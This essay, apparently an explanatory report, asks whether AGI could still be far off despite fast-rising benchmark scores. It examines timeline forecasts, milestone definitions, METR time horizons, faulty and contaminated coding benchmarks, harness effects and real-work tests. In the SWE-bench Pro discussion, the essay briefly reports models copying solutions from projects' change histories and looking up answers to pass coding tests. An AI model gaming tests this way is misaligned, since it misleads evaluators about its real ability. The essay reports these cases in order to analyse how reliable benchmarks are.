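# Whether general AI could still be far off although benchmark scores are rising fast

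## The question, and the argument from benchmarks to an early date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the evidence in the debate over when it will arrive comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let testers compare AI systems. Scores have risen very fast lately. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI released a set of mathematics problems on which the best system scored about 5%. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

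People who know these results well still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In 2026 a standing panel of experts gave 2050 as its median year, while the forecasters at AI Futures Project thought it likely that AI would be able to take over AI research itself during 2027. Both groups may be reading the scores correctly, because a benchmark only shows how fast AI is improving at tasks that someone has managed to turn into a test. The date of AGI also depends on how much human work the tests don't cover, and on whether AI can help with the research needed to reach it.

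### What a timeline is

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a given milestone. Forecasters usually summarise it by the median, the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The median doesn't show how they spread the probability across earlier and later years.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had published a probability distribution, which he has since revised, for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also splits the distribution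 by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who heard "2030" and prepared only for the next term would have covered about a third of the probability.

A widely quoted forecast year can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median dates for that agreement were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore passes one half between those dates, later than the 2050 that people quote.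 These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of separate answers does not necessarily give the median overall forecast.

AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its forecast. It says its members decided in August 2026 to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would delay the milestone without counting against the forecast.

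### Which milestone

The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, and add that the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data inside the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

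The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses one of the more exact definitions of AGI. It requires a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", measured against 2025 human performance. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Even this definition is not quite settled, because a footnote on the same page words the bar differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

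Other forecasters ask about the "full automation of remote work", meaning jobs that people can do entirely through a computer. AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and tracks narrower milestones. It defines them in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and rewords them in later updates, including *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

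| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | What the milestone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (FRI panel) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Physical work; up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation |
| Full automation of remote work | Do the jobs that people now do entirely at a distance (99% of them, in one version of the question) | Physical and on-site work |
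| Automated Coder (AC) | Contribute so much that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools | Choosing what to research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do AI research so well that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Every field other than AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so be able to automate white-collar work | Whether there is enough computing power to do all of it at once |

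AC is a lower bar than its name suggests, because it compares AI without human programmers to human programmers without AI. A company could reach it while a mixed team still did better than either. SAR also requires research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results. In the model, a SAR has to match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one, while using 1% of the company's computing power.

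TED-AI and the FRI definition are similar, but neither is stricter in every respect. The model's working test for TED-AI is the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, after three months of preparation and with the resources of a large technology company. An AI could therefore fail at one in twenty of these jobs and still qualify. The FRI definition exempts no occupation and sets a price limit, but it requires less than top-expert skill. An AI may also be able to automate jobs before it has done so. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this distinction explicit for remote work by requiring that the AI be capable of the jobs, even if there is too little computing power to do them all at once.

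Some people who talk about timelines mean still other events. The blogger Zvi lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including when AI first affects the physical world, when people are functionally out of the loop in AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Years could separate some of these events, so a forecast for one is little help in predicting another without an argument linking them.

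### What the scores measure, and how far they have risen

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, the mathematics set mentioned above, took fourteen months. The news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch had declared it saturated. Two other measures are designed to track progress for longer than a single benchmark can.

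The first is the time horizon, which the evaluation non-profit METR introduced. METR gathers software tasks, finds or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and has an AI system attempt them all. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* = *h*. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and can be much shorter. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more for 50% success and at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. These hours measure human working time, not how long the AI runs, and they do not mean that the AI can replace an employee for that long.

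The curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the new fit, difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

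The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI system. Epoch fits a statistical model that places each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so systems can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI. An ECI score doesn't translate directly into the work a system can do, and no one knows which score would correspond to AGI, so the index is much better for measuring how fast AI is improving than how far it is from AGI.

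The table also includes ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments. The early horizon is from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the later one is from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The index values are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The ARC scores are from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026).

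| Measure | Early value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 (original 50 problems) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (corrected set of 43) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6, at the March 2026 release | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 (released March 2023) | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
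| ECI | 125.8, GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 167, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model sees and acts on a test. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% in a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it had run out of sufficiently long tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have appeared since September. Zvi, in *AI #195*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI.

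### From scores to a date

Forecasters did not always start from benchmarks. For decades the main quantitative method was to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and then ask when machines would have as much. AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that AI's own test results had become the better guide, and it called METR's horizon series the best benchmark then available for the purpose, while conceding that such trends sometimes break. The reasoning that leads from the table to an early date has four premises:

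1. Scores on hard tests are rising fast.
2. The rise will continue.
3. A high score means the ability to do the corresponding work.
4. Whatever the tests omit is small, or will yield at the same pace as the rest.

If all four premises hold, AI will soon be able to do nearly all cognitive work. The table is strong evidence for the first premise but bears only indirectly on the other three. If any of those three is false, general AI could still be far off.

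Someone who doubts premise 2 expects progress to slow before it reaches general AI, because chips, energy, data and money cannot keep growing at recent rates for ever. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Near-term evidence suggests that progress is not about to stop. METR staff who examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But they had changed their minds about such obstacles several times during the review and said they were not confident in the conclusion. Twelve months is also far too short a period to support a thirty-year forecast. AI Futures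 Project's own rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far.

The writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the early forecasts on premise 3. He argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a machine must be able to mark the answers, and that real work is messier, even in computer science. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. His comparison leaves out most of Anthropic's work because Anthropic has not published equally detailed data.

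Customer spending, however, suggests that benchmark scores at least partly track usefulness. AI Futures Project finds that the annual revenue of the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which would be hard to explain if higher scores brought no more useful work. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, so it cannot show that a model does a whole job.

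Premise 4 concerns work that no test covers at all. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a blog post from around the end of 2024, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, moving fast but with a very long way to go. The post points out that testers give AI the bar examination but do not ask it to practise law, and that nobody even thinks of scoring it on running a classroom or sorting out a failing team. The tasks people know how to grade are also the easiest to train a model on, so progress on them may overstate progress on other work. The post's examples date from a weaker generation of models, which have improved enormously since. The logical point does not depend on those examples, because fast progress on the tasks that tests measure cannot show how far AI still has to go on the rest.

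FRI's definition of AGI requires competence in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date of AGI depends on whichever required ability AI gains last. An index such as the ECI combines many abilities, so rapid gains in mathematics and coding can raise it while another ability that a job requires hardly improves.

METR's November update gives early results on some of the omitted work. In one task, Newsroom America writes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR employees judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. These results count against the claim that the omitted part is already small. They are much weaker evidence about whether models will improve at this work at the same pace, because measuring that takes repeated tests. GPT-4 would have done very badly on many of the coding tasks that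 its successors now complete.

A forecaster can think each premise is likely and still end up with a wide range of dates for general AI. Suppose they give premise 2 an 80% chance, premise 3 an 80% chance if premise 2 holds, and premise 4 an 80% chance if both hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the argument has a roughly even chance of failing.

### If AI does the research

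Even if premise 4 is false and the argument fails, AGI could still come early, because AI might speed up the search for whatever it still lacks. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and much of that work resembles the tasks on which scores have risen most. If the missing abilities would take twenty years of research at the old pace, they would take ten years at twice that pace and two years at ten times that pace.

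METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was already improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues derive from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If that factor stayed constant, it would only cut the imagined twenty years to about twelve. Their forecast is so early because they expect the factor to grow, as faster research produces AI that is better at research.

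The argument then depends on whether AI research requires the missing abilities. The Second Thoughts post held that AI could not lead its own improvement without the creativity and broad competence it still lacked, so people would have to supply the breakthroughs first. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo took the opposite view of the two gaps he found most plausible, learning continually on the job and learning from little data. He argued that much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research without either ability, and that the automated research would then soon close both gaps.

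METR's results bear on both views. The models failed to design a useful evaluation, which is a piece of AI research. The doubling at Anthropic is on tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warns that its measure may overstate the real improvement. If progress on judgment has not sped up as much, even dividing the twenty years by two gives too early a date.

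## What benchmark scores leave out

Most of the figures behind early forecasts, like METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, come from tasks whose results are easy to check. A forecaster who derives a date from those figures assumes that a system with a high score can do the corresponding work, which was premise 3 of the argument. This requires the tests to have what test designers call construct validity, meaning that their scores track the ability people want to measure. A written driving exam has some validity as a measure of driving, but an examiner still needs to see the candidate drive.

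An AI system's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its practical value for several reasons. The score may misstate how well the system does the test's own tasks. Even if the score is accurate, people may have to correct the system's work before they can use it. And usable work may still have little effect on what a company produces or earns.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of AI coding. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source software projects. The AI receives a report and the code from before the repair, then tries to fix the bug. Hidden automatic tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those that seemed unfair.

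In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report left out. In one task they require a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the report describes only one. The fault rate is presumably lower among the tasks that o3 did solve, but the faulty tasks found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%.

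Faults like these lower scores, but contamination can raise them. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much of this material three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce from memory. All three reproduced parts of the original repairs or task descriptions word for word, and Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description left out, and also the later software release that introduced it.

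OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in much the same way, but retracted the advice within months. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated review judged 200 of the tasks broken, and engineers who checked the tasks judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the share at about 30%. An independent auditor had already estimated in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

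An estimated 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The top score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because the broken tasks include some with tests so lax that they accept an incomplete repair. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after it found models copying solutions from the projects' own change histories.

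The coding company Cursor tried to measure how much the copying mattered. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that 63% of the successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor's runs came from looking up the answer. When Cursor closed off the change history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of only about 16% of the successful repairs. If those restrictions stopped the copying, the model could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without it, though it may still have remembered some answers from training.

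Coding scores have risen by more than these problems seem able to explain. The same broken tasks were in SWE-bench Pro at the start and the end of the eight months, so they can't explain a gain of 57 points. More copying could explain part of the gain, but Cursor's figures suggest that it would be the smaller part. The problems matter more when comparing models near the top of the scale, where scores differ by only a few points and a forecaster wants to know whether progress has slowed.

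### The software around the model

The same model can score very differently in two different harnesses. The largest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, the test built from unfamiliar games.

In the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models, the model chooses what to write in its visible notes and carries those notes through the game. In the other harness, the Provider Adapter, the model's hidden reasoning stays available from move to move, and a summary replaces the older part of a long conversation. OpenAI showed what difference this could make a few weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded an older model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model was in effect working out the game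 afresh at each turn.

| Model and reasoning effort | Task set | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and older history summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the better memory and reasoning effort set to none than it did without that memory at maximum effort. News outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like gain in the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still enormous.

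Which harness gives the truer score depends on what someone wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the plain one, and a common harness is the only fair way to compare companies. OpenAI replies that its customers use the models with these memory features switched on. OpenAI's position is more relevant to when AGI will arrive, because that depends on what the whole system can do, whoever wrote the parts. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without any change to the model, so people should also be slower to conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability.

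A similar complaint applies to METR's time horizons. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, and that METR doesn't test them. But METR lists both among the harnesses it chooses from when preparing an evaluation, so the objection may be out of date.

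A good harness doesn't make the test more like ordinary work. The ARC-AGI-3 environments have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cites both as reasons for not calling Astra an AGI. Still, the foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI. With its memory features on, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

### Success half the time

The best-known figure for progress is the 50% time horizon, but a 50% success rate is low for most purposes, such as bookkeeping. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success, the horizon was 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Both values come from METR's original set of 170 tasks. METR's later figure of 320 minutes for the same model comes from an enlarged set, so it isn't comparable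 with the 27 minutes.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of almost eleven. The two values also fix the slope of METR's curve, the β in the formula given earlier, at about 0.58. With that slope, the chance of success falls very slowly as tasks get longer: it is 80% at 27 minutes, 50% at just under five hours and about 43% at eight hours. For shorter tasks, the curve gives 90% success at about 7 minutes and 99% at about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But the slow decline does show that this model's failures were only loosely related to task length.

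One commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* suspected that a few failures on tasks of less than a minute had lowered the 80% time horizon. The 50% horizon is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, mainly because the original task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The enlarged set has 31, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

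A low success rate matters less when someone can easily check the result and run the system again, but only if the failures are random. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

Requiring 80% reliability matters less for long-range forecasts. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon is one-eleventh of the 50% horizon, it needs about three and a half doublings to reach the current 50% level. That takes about 15 months at the rate METR measured for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days. As long as the trend holds, the stricter requirement can therefore push a forecast back by a year or two, but hardly by decades.

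The human times used for comparison also make the AI look more capable than it is. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled contractor with no prior context. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster, so a task that METR rates at two hours may take an experienced employee much less time.

### Tasks that a machine can mark

METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Automatic marking is inexpensive and consistent, but it excludes work that a program can't assess, such as writing clear documentation or code that other programmers can maintain.

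Developers also favour tasks that a program can mark when they train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. METR's *Research Update* (2025) concludes that models will probably do better on work that a program can mark than on work that it can't. Benchmarks would then measure the kind of work where AI improves most easily, even if nobody had trained on the test itself and every task were sound.

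How long checkable tasks keep their advantage depends on whether AI models can learn to grade work that is harder to check, such as essays and designs. METR raised this possibility in the same article. If a model's judgment of such work is good enough to train on, the advantage should shrink.

### When people judge the finished work

Open-source software is useful for comparing automatic and human marking because it already has a human standard. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. Even if the code passes every automatic test, they may reject it because it is sloppy, hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the project.

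In a small 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 38% of the attempts passed the tests that the original programmers had written. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it was. But for submissions that had passed the tests, the staff guessed that a person would need only another 26 minutes on average to get the code ready to merge, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours.

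The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much better evidence. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to 95 tasks without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. METR also included 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those this time. Without this control, METR would have blamed the AI for some rejections that were due to inconsistent reviewing. It therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as performing at half the human level.

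After this adjustment, the merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, and others were for code that did not fix the bug, or that fixed it but broke something else, which the automatic tests should have caught.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have done better. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. Still, the comparison shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean a system could fix 60% of the bugs in a real project, although many people read it that way.

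Newer models have taken a harder version of this test. In June 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, published FrontierCode, with criteria from more than 20 maintainers of 36 projects. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest group of tasks, with 13.4% of its changes meeting the maintainers' standard. This does not show a decline from the "roughly half" in METR's study, because Cognition chose these tasks for their difficulty.

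Outside software, the strictest test of finished work is probably the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in 23 fields from architecture to video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work, an average of about 25 hours and 600 dollars a project. The AI gets the full assignment and has to deliver the finished result. Human evaluators compare it with the paid professional's work, and the AI passes only if its version is at least as good.

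When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%.) On 240 projects, this is a rise from 6 to 38. The newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the gain isn't due to the models alone.

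A sixfold gain in about eight months is very fast, but 15.8% is still very low compared with the scores on FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3. It is also low given the time horizons, because if a 16-hour horizon on software tasks carried over to freelance work, one would expect a system to finish close to half of a set of 25-hour projects. METR does not expect horizons to carry over this way. It found similar exponential growth in several other fields but at very different levels, and it thinks horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude.

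AI models look more capable on OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks, which involve producing work such as documents, slides and spreadsheets, and expert reviewers compare the AI's version with a person's. At its launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. Artificial Analysis has since run the tasks on newer models, and in June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points. Those points rank the models against one another, so they can't show how far the 47% rate against people has risen.

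GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, published within weeks of each other, both compared AI with paid professionals on realistic work. The best result was 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, because a short document is far easier to get right than a complete architectural or animation project. A claim that AI "matches professionals" therefore means little without knowing how much of the professionals' work was tested.

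Even the harder index leaves out a lot. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch AI's Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go together with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so in their view even high scores would not mean that AI could take over an entire digital profession. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and adapt when the client changes their mind. An employee has to know which project is worth doing and keep getting better at the job. This ability to keep learning is one of the hurdles discussed in the next section.

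Long tasks are still hard for the newest models even when a program can check the outcome. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks based on professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. The best system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, passes 42.6%. Both score above 70% on a separate measure that seems to give credit for partly finished work. If so, the systems often do most of a task but fail to complete it, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with its code in 2025.

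### Whether messier work improves as fast

All this shows that AI is worse at producing finished work than at passing tests. When general AI arrives depends more on whether its finished work improves as fast as its test scores. If it does, AI will reach each level of real work a fixed time after it reaches that level on tests, and the delay may be short.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original paper on time horizons, contains the best-known argument that AI is improving at a similar pace on test-like tasks and on tasks closer to real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features common in real work and rare in tests, such as a changing environment or the lack of a clear way to tell whether one has succeeded. The AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rate on the messier half rose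 about as fast as on the cleaner half and showed no sign of a plateau.

This is real evidence, but it only compares clean tasks with slightly messier ones. No task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Every task also had automatic marking, however messy it was in other respects.

METR's merge study, a newer check with human judges, offers what METR itself calls weak evidence in the other direction. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. With only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Results also differ between projects. At Sphinx, a documentation tool, the merge rate clearly lagged, but at scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, it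 seems to have risen faster than the automatic score.

The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to METR's merge rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and METR's breakdown of the rejected changes contradicts it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly moved, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, which is an improvement that a count of merges misses. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. A commenter in the discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* added that the newest model METR tested came out just before a jump in quality that most users noticed, around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

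The Remote Labor Index does cover that jump, and its best score has risen about sixfold since. This is the strongest evidence so far that progress extends to long projects with human judges, but it isn't quite conclusive. Low scores can multiply quickly because systems complete the easiest projects first, and the 202 projects that the best system still can't do may be much harder than the 38 it can. METR's November results cover even messier work, in which models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless, but there has been only one round of these results so far.

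On this evidence, AI has improved quickly at some kinds of messy work as well as at tests, though it started from a much lower level on the messy work. For work that depends on judgment over months, nobody has measurements covering a long enough period to show how fast AI is improving, if at all.

### From finished work to what firms produce

If AI were already doing large parts of people's jobs, we would expect companies that use it to produce more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this in software development, and MIT Sloan reported their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

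One explanation is that much of the extra code was not worth having, which would fit what the maintainers said about AI-written changes. Another is that writing code was only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes 13% of the original time and everything else still takes 64%, so the release takes 77% as long as before. That allows 30% more releases, even if all the new code is excellent. The downloads are even weaker evidence, since demand for new software is limited.

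Profits show a similar lag. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A yes-or-no question can't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already had one. Even so, if AI were close to replacing office workers, one would expect such a large increase in use to raise the share of companies reporting an effect.

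By contrast, revenue has grown quickly at the companies that sell AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from 6 billion dollars in 2024 to more than 20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed 65 billion dollars by the end of July. Like the link between revenue and the ECI, this growth suggests that the products are useful. But a company can pay a great deal for AI that makes its programmers faster and still need all of them. Competition may also pass the benefit on to the company's customers, so that it never appears in profits.

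Slow adoption is poor evidence about capability because it has many other causes. Even if the AI is excellent, a firm needs time to reorganise its work, give the AI access to its data, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and train people to check the results. Surveys also reflect the models that firms had months ago. A sceptic can fairly reply that a system as capable as a good remote employee would need much less reorganisation, because firms already know how to take on remote employees. Slow results therefore become harder to blame on firms as AI approaches AGI in the FRI sense.

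Evidence that doesn't depend on customers is more useful here. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators give the AI system a whole project and examine the result, so no manager can limit how it is used. The best system still fails on more than four in five projects. The slow growth Naam found inside OpenAI is also useful because staff there have early access to the newest models and know how to use them, though his figures cover only about four months.

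## The hurdles that may remain

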